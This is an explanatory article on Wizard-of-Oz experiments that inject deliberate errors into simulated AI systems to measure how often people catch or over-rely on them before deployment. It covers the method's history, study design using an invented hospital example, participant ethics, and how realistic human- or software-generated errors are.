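# Wizard-of-Oz studies for measuring how people rely on AI errors before deployment

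## What is a Wizard-of-Oz study, and what does it mean to rely on an AI error?

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which participants use a seemingly automatic system that a hidden person wholly or partly operates. Researchers call this person the wizard, after the title character of L. Frank Baum's novel, who turns out to be a man working a machine from behind a curtain. Engineers and psychologists developed the method to try out technology that nobody could yet build. Before a real system exists or reaches the public, researchers can also have the wizard make deliberate mistakes and count how often participants catch them and how often they act on them.

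In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (2020), Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves describe 21 sessions they ran to find out how laboratory staff would naturally phrase commands to a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot had no speech recognition, so a researcher secretly controlled it. In one session, a participant in a food chemistry laboratory faces the robot and some small piles of debris. A researcher explains that the robot takes spoken instructions and that there is no right or wrong way to give them. After some hesitation, the participant tells the robot to move forward and clean. The robot replies that it will clean forward, beeps, and rolls out of its dock. A second researcher, sitting in the same room with a laptop and posing as an observer, has heard the instruction and started the robot.

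Both researchers have to work to maintain the illusion. They share a written protocol and an outline of the kinds of request the robot will accept, so that the wizard answers similar requests in similar ways. They also need a cover story that leads participants to believe the system is a real AI. Porcheron adds in *Performing the Wizards of Oz* that the researcher beside the participant has to present everything that happens, including any odd behaviour, as the robot's doing. The illusion matters in a study of reliance because a participant who suspects a person is behind the machine may be judging how reliable that person is.

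The vacuum study didn't include deliberate errors, but researchers could add them. The wizard would have the robot announce one area and drive to another at moments chosen in advance, and the researchers would record whether the participant stopped it. One of the five scenarios already had participants interrupt the robot mid-job.

### Where the method came from

The Wizard-of-Oz method was in use before it got that name. Porcheron and colleagues point to work on airline ticket machines in the 1970s and note that early users called the method "experimenter in the loop". Two projects in the early 1980s gave it the form people now recognise.

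A listening typewriter would display a letter as its author spoke it, but speech recognition was not yet good enough to build one. In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) simulated several versions to find out whether an imperfect one would still be worth having. Participants dictated letters, some in isolated words and some in continuous speech, to versions that appeared to recognise 1,000 words, 5,000 words or any word at all. In simulations of this kind, a hidden skilled typist acted as the recogniser, as Murray, Arnott and colleagues explain in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*. Gould and colleagues concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users.

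The restricted vocabularies are an early case of researchers deliberately limiting a simulated machine's performance, since the typist could presumably have understood every word. But a limited vocabulary is very different from a plausible wrong answer. The experiment also studied usefulness and didn't count how many mistakes people missed. It showed a practical limit of the method, because the simulated machine could seem only as fast as its typist. In a later partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, the operator used a machine shorthand system instead of the ordinary keyboard.

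The name came from the other project. J. F. Kelley wanted a calendar program that business people with no computer training could use by typing plain English. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes what he called the "OZ paradigm". Participants typed their real appointments into a terminal. Kelley sat in another room with a second terminal that echoed each keystroke, intercepted the messages, and supplied answers where the program had none. Participants knew that he was next door watching the printout, but not that he could step into the conversation.

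At first Kelley simulated all of the language processing himself. He then wrote a rough program from the sentences he had collected and ran it with 15 participants, intervening when it failed and extending its dictionaries after each session. He had to intervene less and less. In a final test, six more people used the program without a wizard, and it handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts failures.

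Kelley, the original wizard, stepped in so that the unfinished program's errors would not stall the conversation. In a study of reliance, the wizard instead introduces errors, giving a wrong answer at chosen moments despite knowing the right one.

### Three ways to simulate an AI that makes mistakes

In the classic Wizard-of-Oz study, a human wizard responds in the moment to whatever the participant does. The wizard need not do everything by hand. Porcheron and colleagues cite a literature review that found 16 variations of this arrangement, differing in whether a person stands in for the system's input (such as recognising speech), its processing, its output, or some combination.

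In a scripted simulation, the researchers write every output in advance, both correct and incorrect, and software displays them at set points, so no hidden person operates the system. Participants reading X-rays, for example, might see an "AI diagnosis" for each image, with false diagnoses at images 4, 11 and 17 for everyone in the study.

In the newest arrangement, researchers instruct a real language model to make a mistake, such as recommending the wrong drug and arguing for it, and participants then talk with the model directly. A mistake made this way is a prompted error. It is artificial only in that researchers told the model to make it.

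Many current studies of a "simulated AI" have no live wizard, probably because their tasks don't need one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of studies around 2020 in which an AI advises and a person decides, and in most of them the advice was a single label, which a script can supply. Open conversation is harder to script, so researchers need either a person or a model to produce the replies. The choice affects cost, control and realism, so readers of any result about "AI errors" should find out early whether a script, a person or a model produced them.

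### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

Reliance is acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude toward the system. People often use the words interchangeably, which causes problems because a questionnaire can record trust but not what someone did with a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on good expectations of someone else's conduct, and over-reliance as behaviour. They add that the link between the two is not linear. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A tired clerk who thinks poorly of a tool may still accept its suggestions because checking each one takes ten minutes, while a pharmacist who thinks highly of the same tool may check everything because a mistake could kill someone.

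For a single output, the simplest way to record behaviour has two parts: whether the output was right, and whether the user accepted it.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects or corrects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Detection |

Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, defines it similarly. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that users notice and reject or correct. It has to be read alongside the top row of the table, because a person who rejects everything lets no errors through but also gets no use out of the system.

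Kelley's final test can fill in the bottom row. The six users stored 87 appointments, and the program stored five of them wrongly. It displayed its interpretation each time, so users had a chance to check. They noticed and corrected two of the errors, and the other three stayed in the calendar. The detection rate was therefore two in five, though Kelley was measuring the program and did not calculate one.

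The table simplifies how people behave. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have already believed it, in which case the AI changed nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that acceptance in general does not separate reliance from prior agreement. Some researchers therefore use a stricter definition of over-reliance, which adds the condition that the person would probably have done better alone. Applying it requires knowing what the person would have answered without the AI, so many studies collect an answer before showing the advice.

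The table is also hard to apply to language models, because their outputs can be partly correct, or can concern matters of taste and judgement where no answer key exists. A wrong date in a calendar clearly belongs in the bottom row, but when a long, mostly sound answer contains one false sentence, someone has to decide what counts as accepting it. Studies with deliberate errors avoid some of this difficulty, because the researchers choose the false sentence and know where it is.

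### Natural errors and injected errors

The five wrong appointments in Kelley's test were natural errors, which a real system makes without anyone intending them. An injected error is one that researchers put into the output on purpose, through a wizard, a script or a prompt.

Natural errors are the ones people will actually meet, but they are hard to study, as Kelley's study illustrates. The error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) was 5.7 percent, counting only wrongly stored appointments, so six sessions averaging over an hour each yielded five errors. Three of the five went uncorrected, and all three came from one participant, who typed times without a colon ("630" for 6:30). We can't tell from this whether people in general miss 60 percent of a calendar program's mistakes or whether one person had an unlucky habit.

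Injecting errors removes that difficulty. Researchers can give every participant the same mistake at the same point, show each person enough mistakes to measure their reliance, and vary one feature of the mistake at a time. They also know the correct answer beforehand, whereas with natural errors someone has to establish it afterwards. But because a person invents or requests the injected errors, they may not resemble the mistakes an AI really makes, and they may occur far more often than natural errors do.

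### Why measure before release

The most obvious reason to study reliance before deployment is cost. If a team finds that people miss wrong answers in a simulated assistant, it can change the display or add a confirmation step before anyone has built the system around the old design. The other reason is to prevent harm. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six non-existent cases generated by a language model, and they warn that doctors may follow an incorrect diagnosis and programmers may ship insecure code. A team that waits to count natural errors in live use has to let some of them through.

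Much safety planning also assumes that a person will catch the AI's errors. Passi and Vorvoreanu observe that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Whether users can catch those failures is an empirical question, and the answer varies by product.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must enable the people in charge of oversight to detect anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also enable those people to stay aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

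This duty does not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the relevant date arrives generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

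Article 14 of the AI Act sets no detection rate and prescribes no test. It concerns awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of the bias and still accept a wrong output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that a requirement of awareness is difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An experiment with deliberate errors would give a provider some evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

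The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to asking for data on behaviour. Its non-binding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends that manufacturers submit data on how people use a device whenever a risk analysis indicates that mistakes in use could cause serious harm. The guidance states that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and that many such errors "cannot be anticipated until device use is simulated and observed", reasoning that also suits AI errors well.

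The guidance separates formative evaluation, which manufacturers do during development to find weaknesses in an interface, from validation testing, which they do at the end on the final interface. Both can include simulated use, but a Wizard-of-Oz study fits most naturally into formative evaluation, while the AI is unfinished. The FDA's definition of a use error excludes results caused solely by device failure, so it would seem to cover a clinician who accepts a wrong AI reading that the manufacturer expected clinicians to catch. But the definition of validation testing does not require the tasks to include wrong outputs, and a test in which the AI is always right would not show whether clinicians over-rely on it.

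A manufacturer or laboratory that wants such a number before release therefore has to create the errors, which raises two doubts. A session with a simulated system may not measure reliance at all, because participants know they are in a study and usually have little to lose. The errors that a wizard, script or prompt supplies may also differ from the deployed system's errors in how often they occur or how hard they are to spot.

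## How is a study with injected errors set up and run?

This section uses an invented study to make the steps concrete. A hospital is considering an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient now takes and what follow-up is due. Before the hospital commits to a real system, researchers ask 30 clinicians to review 40 drafts each from a simulated one. Eight of each clinician's drafts contain an injected error. The clinician can edit a draft, sign it, or type a question to the assistant.

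### Choosing the task and writing the errors

The researchers need a task whose correct answers they know in advance. Here they write 40 fictional patient records, and two senior physicians agree on a correct summary for each. The clinician also has to be able to detect every error from what they can see. If a draft gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner and the record on screen lists no dose, a clinician who signs the draft couldn't have caught the error.

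It helps if people do the task well unaided, because then a mistake that matches the wrong advice probably came from that advice. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified pictures of tissue samples by their predominant colour. Those helped by a biased simulated AI made mistakes on the one type of sample that the AI got wrong, and almost none on the rest.

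Writing plausible errors takes people who know the work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist write the cases for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, which reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed incorrect grades. They also had ChatGPT-4o grade exercises and checked that the invented errors resembled its mistakes. The hospital team could use the same approach to collect errors such as omitted medicines, doses from an outdated list and follow-up appointments at the wrong clinic. They would enter these in an error repository, a table that puts a wrong version beside each correct passage. A tool called Wizard of Errors helps designers add such errors to a simulation.

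Eight wrong drafts in 40 is an error rate of 20 percent, which gives each clinician enough errors to count, though the rate may affect how many of them people catch. If every clinician saw errors in the same eight patients' drafts, a low detection rate might only mean that those eight records were confusing. So the team writes one error for each of the 40 patients, divides the patients into five sets of eight, and divides the clinicians into five groups of six. Each group sees errors in a different set. Every patient's draft is then wrong for six clinicians and right for the other 24, and the whole study contains 240 encounters with an error.

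The position of the errors matters because an early failure can put people off a system. For this reason, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, kept wrong recommendations out of the first ten of 60 trials. The hospital team keeps the first five drafts correct and shuffles the rest. The results will therefore apply only to clinicians whose experience began well, whereas a real assistant may well fail on its first morning.

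### The wizard's interface and training

Software can display the drafts, which the researchers wrote in advance. The wizard responds to anything they could not prepare for, such as a clinician asking why the assistant left out a medicine.

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 17 academics and three designers of voice interfaces who had run Wizard-of-Oz studies. The work is older than its publication date suggests, since its literature search dates from December 2013. Nine interviewees named delay as a problem and attributed it to typing, having too much to attend to at once, or a lack of training. Seven mentioned hiding the wizard, and seven mentioned consistency. One explained that if the wizard's behaviour varies, researchers can't tell which version of the interface a participant is responding to.

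Only two interviewees mentioned simulating errors, perhaps because most used the method to explore designs or collect data. One interviewee suggested giving the wizard a single well-defined job and leaving the errors and delays to the software. That would suit the discharge study, where the software can put the wrong dose into the draft and into any stored reply that mentions the dose. The wizard then doesn't need to know which drafts are wrong, and so can't accidentally reveal the errors.

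Automation can also make the wizard's job harder. In *Supporting the Wizard*, Schlögl, Schneider and colleagues had four people play a simulated adviser on internet contracts, with 32 prepared utterances. The interface offered a new set of replies at each stage and filtered the available contracts automatically. Even people who knew the dialogue struggled to find the right reply, and they kept adjusting the filters by hand because they couldn't tell what the software had already done. Three new wizards had less trouble with a revised version that had tabs and manual filters.

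Neither version showed the wizard how long a customer needed to read a message. In the first test, when a customer took more than about ten seconds to read, the wizards sent another message, such as "I can't understand you". In the hospital study, an extra message could spoil a measurement, because a clinician about to sign a wrong draft might take it as a cue to look again.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues hired five customer-support professionals as the wizards behind a travel-planning chatbot. The wizards practised with the researchers, received feedback on trial conversations and used template replies for common exchanges. If a participant asked about something outside their database of hotels and flights, the wizards replied that they didn't have that information. The researchers described the chatbot differently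 to different participants, and the wizards didn't know which description each participant had read.

The hospital's wizards most need to practise responding when a clinician types "Are you sure about this dose?" about a dose that is wrong. If one wizard apologises and another insists, the detection rate will depend partly on who was on duty. The team agrees that wizards will reply neutrally, stating that the assistant took the dose from the patient's record and asking whether the clinician wants to change it. Two wizards rehearse on spare cases until they nearly always choose the same reply.

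No script covers everything. In the robot vacuum sessions that Porcheron and colleagues recorded, the wizard used a laptop with prepared replies, some with blanks to fill in, and a tablet app that drove the robot. When one participant told the robot to "move", a verb missing from the script, the wizard accepted it. The researchers noted the decision so that they would treat later participants the same way.

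Another participant said they would direct the robot to a new area. The wizard had the robot reply that it didn't understand, although under the script it arguably should have asked where to clean. In a study of reliance, a slip like this adds an unplanned error, so researchers have to log every reply and identify these errors before they count anything.

### Why participants have to believe in the machine

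Concealing the wizard matters because people can respond differently to the same advice depending on whether they think it comes from a human or a machine. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, had 48 people answer 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival over a messaging app. The assistant was presented to half of them as a chatbot called COCCO and to the other half as Hugo, a researcher with a smiling profile picture. An experimenter sent the messages to both groups, following the same script. On up to ten of the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whatever it was, and offered a chance to change it. People changed their answer 63.7 percent of the time for the chatbot and 31 percent for the human. When the assistant gave no hint to support its contradiction, the figures were 50 and 12.8 percent.

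COCCO and Hugo differed in more than their labels. COCCO took about two seconds to reply and Hugo about twelve, and Hugo's wording was more varied and included small typing errors. Participants may also have guessed that the study was about the chatbot and that the researchers wanted them to follow it. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because the people who followed COCCO more often tended to think they had scored worse. But someone could follow the chatbot because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and still expect to lose points. The rates at which participants followed the assistant also aren't rates of over-reliance, because it contradicted both right and wrong answers.

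Goulas and colleagues better isolated the effect of labeling a grade as human or AI. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI system. This grade was always wrong, because the fair grade was either 8 or 2. Teachers could work out the fair grade from a checklist that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

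When the fair grade was 8, the average distance was 1.38 points if the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or about 22 percent. So teachers let an overly harsh grade stand more readily when they thought it came from an AI. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

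The experiment had no wizard and no conversation, and each teacher made only one decision, with the answer readily available. Still, it suggests why researchers can't simply correct for suspicion afterwards. A clinician who guesses that a colleague is typing may respond differently to some errors but not others, so no fixed adjustment would show how they would have responded to a machine.

The survival questions also support having the wizard reply neutrally about the dose. If a bare contradiction from a chatbot changed people's answers half the time, a wizard who defended a wrong dose could persuade a clinician to accept an error they had already caught. The study would then measure persuasion as well as detection.

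### The cover story, and what to say about errors

As a cover story, the hospital tells the clinicians that it is testing an assistant that drafts summaries from the patient record, and that they remain responsible for whatever they sign.

The description of the bot needs care because it can affect people's reactions. Khadpe and colleagues told some participants that the bot was modelled after a "toddler" and others that it was modelled after, for example, a trained professional travel assistant. Although the wizards gave both groups the same service, participants who had read a description suggesting low competence later rated their willingness to keep using the bot at 4.25 out of 5, against 3.42 for those whose description suggested high competence. These ratings measure attitudes rather than reliance, but a cover story that praises the assistant might change behaviour too.

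Warnings about errors change behaviour. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 students classified 60 tissue samples for a fictitious disease, with a recommendation from a simulated AI beside each one. Ten of the recommendations were wrong. Students who received no information about accuracy followed the wrong advice on 29 percent of those ten samples. Students who had read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct followed it on 20 percent, and those who had read that 20 percent were wrong followed it on 13 percent.

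The two messages contain the same information, so the wording may matter, but the statistical support for that is weak. The groups that received the two messages did not differ significantly from each other. In the follow-up comparisons, the only significant difference was between the "20 percent wrong" group and the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the wrong recommendations. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute used a general warning about AI errors, which gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

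A warning therefore changes what the study measures. Clinicians who have just read that the assistant makes mistakes are partly inspecting it, so their detection rate shows how well they find errors when they are looking for them. Without the warning, the rate is closer to what they catch in ordinary work. Either rate can be useful, but a hospital that assumes clinicians will catch as many errors in ordinary work as they did after a warning will overestimate its safety. It is sensible to show clinicians the same notice that the finished product will carry. A consent form that mentions deliberate mistakes would also act as a warning, probably a stronger one than any product would display.

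### Piloting and running the sessions

In the pilot, a few clinicians who won't take part in the main study proofread the drafts with injected errors, knowing that each contains one. If none of them can find a particular error, the team rewrites it. Others go through a full session with the wizard so that the team can check the timing and ask what they thought of the assistant.

Pilots also expose technical problems that would break the illusion. When Porcheron and colleagues piloted their study, they found that a robot stopped in the middle of the floor could lose track of its position. In the real sessions, when a participant told the robot to stop, the wizard sent it back to its dock. The robot paused for about half a minute before setting off, long enough for the participant to give another command.

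The sessions begin with practice. Vicente and Matute required at least five correct classifications out of six before the main task, so that later mistakes would not just reflect confusion about the instructions. The hospital's clinicians practise on two correct drafts and then start on the 40. The work takes two hours at three minutes a draft, and the team splits it into two sittings. The software records every edit, question and signature with its time. The log also needs a backup, since a researcher whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed had lost data when logging failed.

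Things will still go wrong, and the staff have to handle them without dropping the cover story. In one vacuum session, the robot stalled in front of its base. The researcher beside the participant said it seemed to have a problem, and the wizard typed "I have a problem" for the robot to speak. The researcher then said they would tell the robot to clean the area in front of itself, which also let the wizard know what to do next. The hospital's wizards would need a similar way to explain a fault, such as a stored message that the assistant is restarting.

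### Checking for suspicion

After the task, the researchers have to find out which participants suspected that a person was behind the assistant. Asking this directly could suggest the idea, so Khadpe and colleagues asked participants how they thought the system worked technically. Two coders read the answers separately and identified the same 13 people as suspecting a human. Most of them had become suspicious because of a typing error or a slow reply. The researchers excluded all 13, which left 140 participants. They report a suspicion rate of 10.4 percent, apparently by dividing 13 by the 125 participants they had calculated they would need. Dividing by all 153 participants, including those excluded, gives 8.5 percent.

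The hospital's software can address both giveaways by checking the spelling of anything the wizard types and holding every reply for the same number of seconds, so that a stored answer arrives no faster than an improvised one. The delay has to give the wizard enough time to reply while still being short enough to pass for a machine's. The pilot can help to settle its length.

A study with injected errors also has to check whether participants suspected that the errors were planted. Clinicians may fully believe that the assistant is a machine and still work this out, and then they will be trying to spot the errors. In the survival experiment, 16 of the 48 participants commented that the assistant might be misleading or manipulating them. The hospital team therefore asks clinicians what they thought the study was about, then whether anything about the assistant's mistakes seemed odd, and only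 at the end whether they suspected that a person was behind the assistant or that an error was deliberate.

Excluding suspicious participants can also distort the result. Someone who notices a typing error or an odd pause may be good at noticing a wrong dose too, so excluding such people could make the measured detection rate too low. The team sets its exclusion rule before the first session and reports the results with and without the excluded clinicians.

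### Consent, debriefing and advice that sticks

People can't give fully informed consent when researchers conceal a central fact about the study. The researchers can still disclose everything else that might affect the decision to take part, and have an ethics committee judge whether the concealment is justified. The hospital's consent form says how long the sessions last, what the software records, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. It promises that no manager will see an individual clinician's results, because a record of missed errors could damage someone's career. The form must also make clear that researchers will read whatever the clinicians type, since people may tell a machine things they would keep from a colleague.

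In the debriefing, participants learn what they were not told earlier. Khadpe and colleagues told their participants the real purpose of the study and that they had been talking to a human. The hospital team also has to disclose the injected errors and explain why it used them. It then lets clinicians withdraw their data. Since the 30 clinicians may work together, the team asks them not to discuss the study until everyone has finished.

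People can keep repeating an AI's errors after they stop using it. Once the students had completed 60 assisted trials, Vicente and Matute told them that the AI had been disconnected and had them classify more samples alone. Students without accuracy information misclassified 19 percent of the type of sample on which the AI had always been wrong, but only 3 percent of samples mixed in the same proportion with the other colour predominating. Vicente and Matute had made up the disease, partly for ethical reasons, so repeating the error could do no harm outside the laboratory.

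Injected errors of medical knowledge carry a risk that copying errors don't, because clinicians might remember a false fact and apply it to real patients. They could do this with a wrong maximum dose for people with kidney disease, for example, but a draft that gives a fictional patient somebody else's dose contains no general claim about the drug. Injecting only copying errors is safest, but then the study can't show how clinicians respond when an assistant gets medical facts wrong. If the hospital wants to know that, the debriefing has to show each such error beside the correct information and give clinicians a written copy to keep. Both sittings then have to take place on the same day, so that no clinician works a shift between reading the wrong dose and learning the right one.

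## Who should produce the errors: a hidden person, a script or a real model told to err?

In the invented hospital study, software inserted errors that the team had written beforehand, and the wizard only answered questions. The team could instead have let the wizard decide, draft by draft, when and how the assistant would err. That takes less preparation and lets the wizard adapt the mistakes to what a clinician does. But it only works if a person can err the way a machine does, and the limited evidence suggests that people are bad at this.

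### Can a person imitate a machine's mistakes?

*Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) describes a web interface for a wizard who simulates a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. Before a session, the designer uploads an error repository with a row for each correct label. Each row lists four wrong outputs, one for each type of error that Jansen and Colombo adapted from research on recognising handwritten equations. The last column below shows the row for oats, from a repository they wrote for a smart kitchen worktop.

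| Error type | What goes wrong | Example | Output for oats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The system picks out the wrong part of the input | It recognises a face in a picture in the background instead of the person in front | Cinnamon |
| Similarity | The answer is wrong but related to the right one | It labels sugar as salt | Flour |
| Wild | The answer has no apparent relation to the right one | It labels sugar as a carrot | Carrots |
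| No-recognition | The system gives no answer | It does not respond when a face appears | None |

During a session, the wizard sees what the user has put in front of the system and selects the correct label. The wizard then sets a confidence score (a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct) and sends either the correct label or one of the four errors. The wizard can also choose a target accuracy, and a running score shows whether to make more or fewer mistakes to reach it.

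Jansen and Colombo tested whether designers could imitate a model this way by giving the interface to 10 industrial design students, all of whom had used machine learning in at least one project. The students played the wizard for the worktop, which would recognise ingredients from camera images. The test took place online because of Covid restrictions, with a video in place of a live user. The video showed someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls and paused after each one so that the student could respond. Each student went through it twice, aiming for 50 percent accuracy and then 70 percent, and explained their choices aloud.

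In the first round, the simulated model was right 59.1 percent of the time on average. That is about five errors in 12 instead of the target six, and Jansen and Colombo report that the students hesitated to make mistakes at the beginning. In the second round, the average was 68.7 percent. The target was 70 percent, which is not a whole number of the 12 ingredients, so the students came about as close as they could. People who can see a running score can apparently hit a target error rate, at least roughly.

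The students did much worse at choosing which mistakes to make. They mostly picked similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones, because they chose whichever wrong label seemed reasonable. One student said that a no-recognition error would be "weird to make because I know what it is". The students also made errors where they themselves were unsure. They gave a wrong output for coconut oil 85 percent of the time (17 times in 20), against 31.8 percent for the other ingredients. One student had never used coconut oil and didn't know what it should look like. Eggs and carrots seemed easy because of their distinctive shapes, although a real model would also have to recognise them in other forms.

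A wizard with these habits could make people look more gullible than they would be with the real system. If the wizard errs on whatever looks unfamiliar, the errors will tend to fall where participants are also unsure, and participants will miss more of them. A real vision model might get an egg wrong because of the lighting, and anybody standing at the worktop would notice. Mistaking one thing for a similar one is presumably also harder to notice than a wild error.

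The confidence scores could bias a study in the opposite direction. Students gave higher scores to correct answers, and correctness explained about 13 percent of the variation in the scores. Jansen and Colombo contrast this with real models, which can be just as confident when they are wrong, although a well-calibrated model is also more confident on average when it is right. But the wizard knows the truth about every item, and a participant who learns that low scores go with mistakes has a clue that the finished product may not provide.

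These results come from ten students at one faculty, and Jansen and Colombo call them preliminary. The test used a video in place of users, so it shows how wizards choose errors but not whether users would have responded differently to a real model's errors. Better training might help, since only two of the students could correctly define a segmentation error afterwards. The interface can only simulate tasks in which the wizard can see the right answer, such as labelling an egg, and not tasks like predicting which patients will be back in hospital within a month.

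Speech researchers had reached a similar view long before. *Design by simulation*, a section of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, considers a wizard imitating a recogniser that gets 95 percent of words right. The wizard would have to get one word in 20 wrong, more or less at random, despite hearing it perfectly well, which the handbook calls "almost impossible". Some recognisers adapt to a speaker's voice and make fewer errors as a conversation goes on, which would be even harder to imitate. The handbook also notes that specifications often state how many errors a system makes but rarely what kinds.

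### How rare are deliberate errors?

In a 2012 review, Riek examined 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots published between 2001 and 2011 and found that two of them (3.7 percent) reported measuring wizard error. Jansen and Colombo cite this review when they state that only 3.7 percent of such studies include deliberate errors, but the figure doesn't measure that. In the guidelines proposed after the review, Riek asks how experimenters controlled for both deliberate and accidental errors, so the category isn't limited to planned mistakes. Experimenters could also have planned mistakes without measuring the wizard's other errors.

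The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many studies included deliberate errors, but it does show that hardly any studies reported checking their wizards' performance. Only 5.4 percent of the experiments reported training the wizard beforehand, so it is hard to know what participants in the rest were responding to.

### Letting software make the mistakes

As a remedy, Jansen and Colombo suggest that the designers decide in advance how many errors of each type a session will contain. The wizard only identifies the right answer, and the software replaces some of the right answers at random. The wizard's own uncertainty about coconut oil then doesn't affect where the errors fall, but the wizard can no longer adjust the errors during the session.

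Corrupting a wizard's output dates back to the listening typewriter, which Schlögl and colleagues cite as a case where technology overwrote the wizard's response to make the performance more realistic. But a project from the early 2000s showed that random errors aren't necessarily realistic.

Stuttle, Williams and Young, in *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, wanted conversations from which a program could learn to manage a spoken dialogue. The user talks to a wizard in another room and hears the wizard's voice, but the wizard only sees the user's words on a screen. The researchers tell both of them that the text comes from automatic speech recognition (ASR), but a hidden typist transcribes what the user says and software adds errors to the transcript. Both people hear a ticking sound while they wait. The typist usually needs a few seconds and the software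 one or two, which the researchers considered not unrealistic for a recogniser of the time.

The software imitates the way a recogniser confuses sounds. It first replaces any misspelt or unknown word with a similar-sounding word from its vocabulary, then uses a pronunciation dictionary to turn the sentence into phones, the individual sounds of speech. Next it replaces some phones with others, using a confusion matrix that lists which phones a recogniser might output in place of each one and how likely each substitution is. It can also drop phones. The software then converts the altered phones back into words, using the same dictionary and a language model that favours word sequences common in that kind of speech. The result is a ranked list of possible sentences, one of which the software shows to the wizard. To produce more errors, the researchers can make substitutions more likely in the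 matrix or have the software pick a sentence from further down the list.

The usual measure of such errors is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words the person actually said.

Stuttle and colleagues compared their simulation with a real recogniser on a standard set of spoken questions about air travel. They added car noise to the recordings to vary the real recogniser's error rate. They also built a naive simulation that deleted, inserted or substituted each word with a fixed probability and chose the substitutes at random. They then used a parser to extract the meaningful details from all three sets of text, and calculated a combined score from how many of the details it found and how many of its extractions were correct.

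At the same word error rate, the parser recovered much less from the naive text than from the real recogniser's, and its score on the naive text fell faster as errors increased. The sound-based simulation followed the real recogniser fairly closely, though its text was slightly easier for the parser. Stuttle and colleagues suggest that the naive text was harder because the naive version treats each word separately, whereas one error by a real recogniser affects the chance of another nearby. If errors cluster, more of the sentence may stay intact. A study that matches only the error rate of a future product may therefore simulate it badly.

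The match has limits, though, because a parser judged it and a person may not find the same errors hard. Stuttle and colleagues noticed that when they gave the language model little weight, the software produced confusions such as "weigh two" for "way to", which count as two wrong words but are easy for a reader to repair. A study of reliance needs to check whether people notice simulated errors about as often as real ones.

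The errors also affect what the wizard reads rather than what the user hears, which makes them unsuitable for measuring reliance. If the hospital team ran its assistant's replies through the same software, the summaries would be full of sound-alike words, and clinicians would stop trusting them because they looked broken. The team would need to change the content instead, by swapping one medicine or dose for another from its error repository. The equivalent of the confusion matrix would be a table of how often a real model makes each swap, which the team could estimate from that model's drafts.

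In *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel*, Williams and Young used the set-up with different word error rates and found that users seldom said directly that the wizard had misunderstood them. Researchers who inject errors therefore can't rely on complaints to learn which errors people noticed. As the error rate rose, the wizard also took more initiative, mainly to check that the two had understood each other. A real system might not do this, in which case more of its errors would go uncaught than the wizard's sessions suggest.

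Software can also choose the errors in a system's output and leave a person to deliver them. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 adults played the board game Connect 4 with a robot teammate. A solver program worked out the moves, and a hidden wizard made the robot suggest them. In one of the three rounds, the robot suggested the second-best move on every turn after its first. The researchers avoided the worst move because players could easily have identified it as bad.

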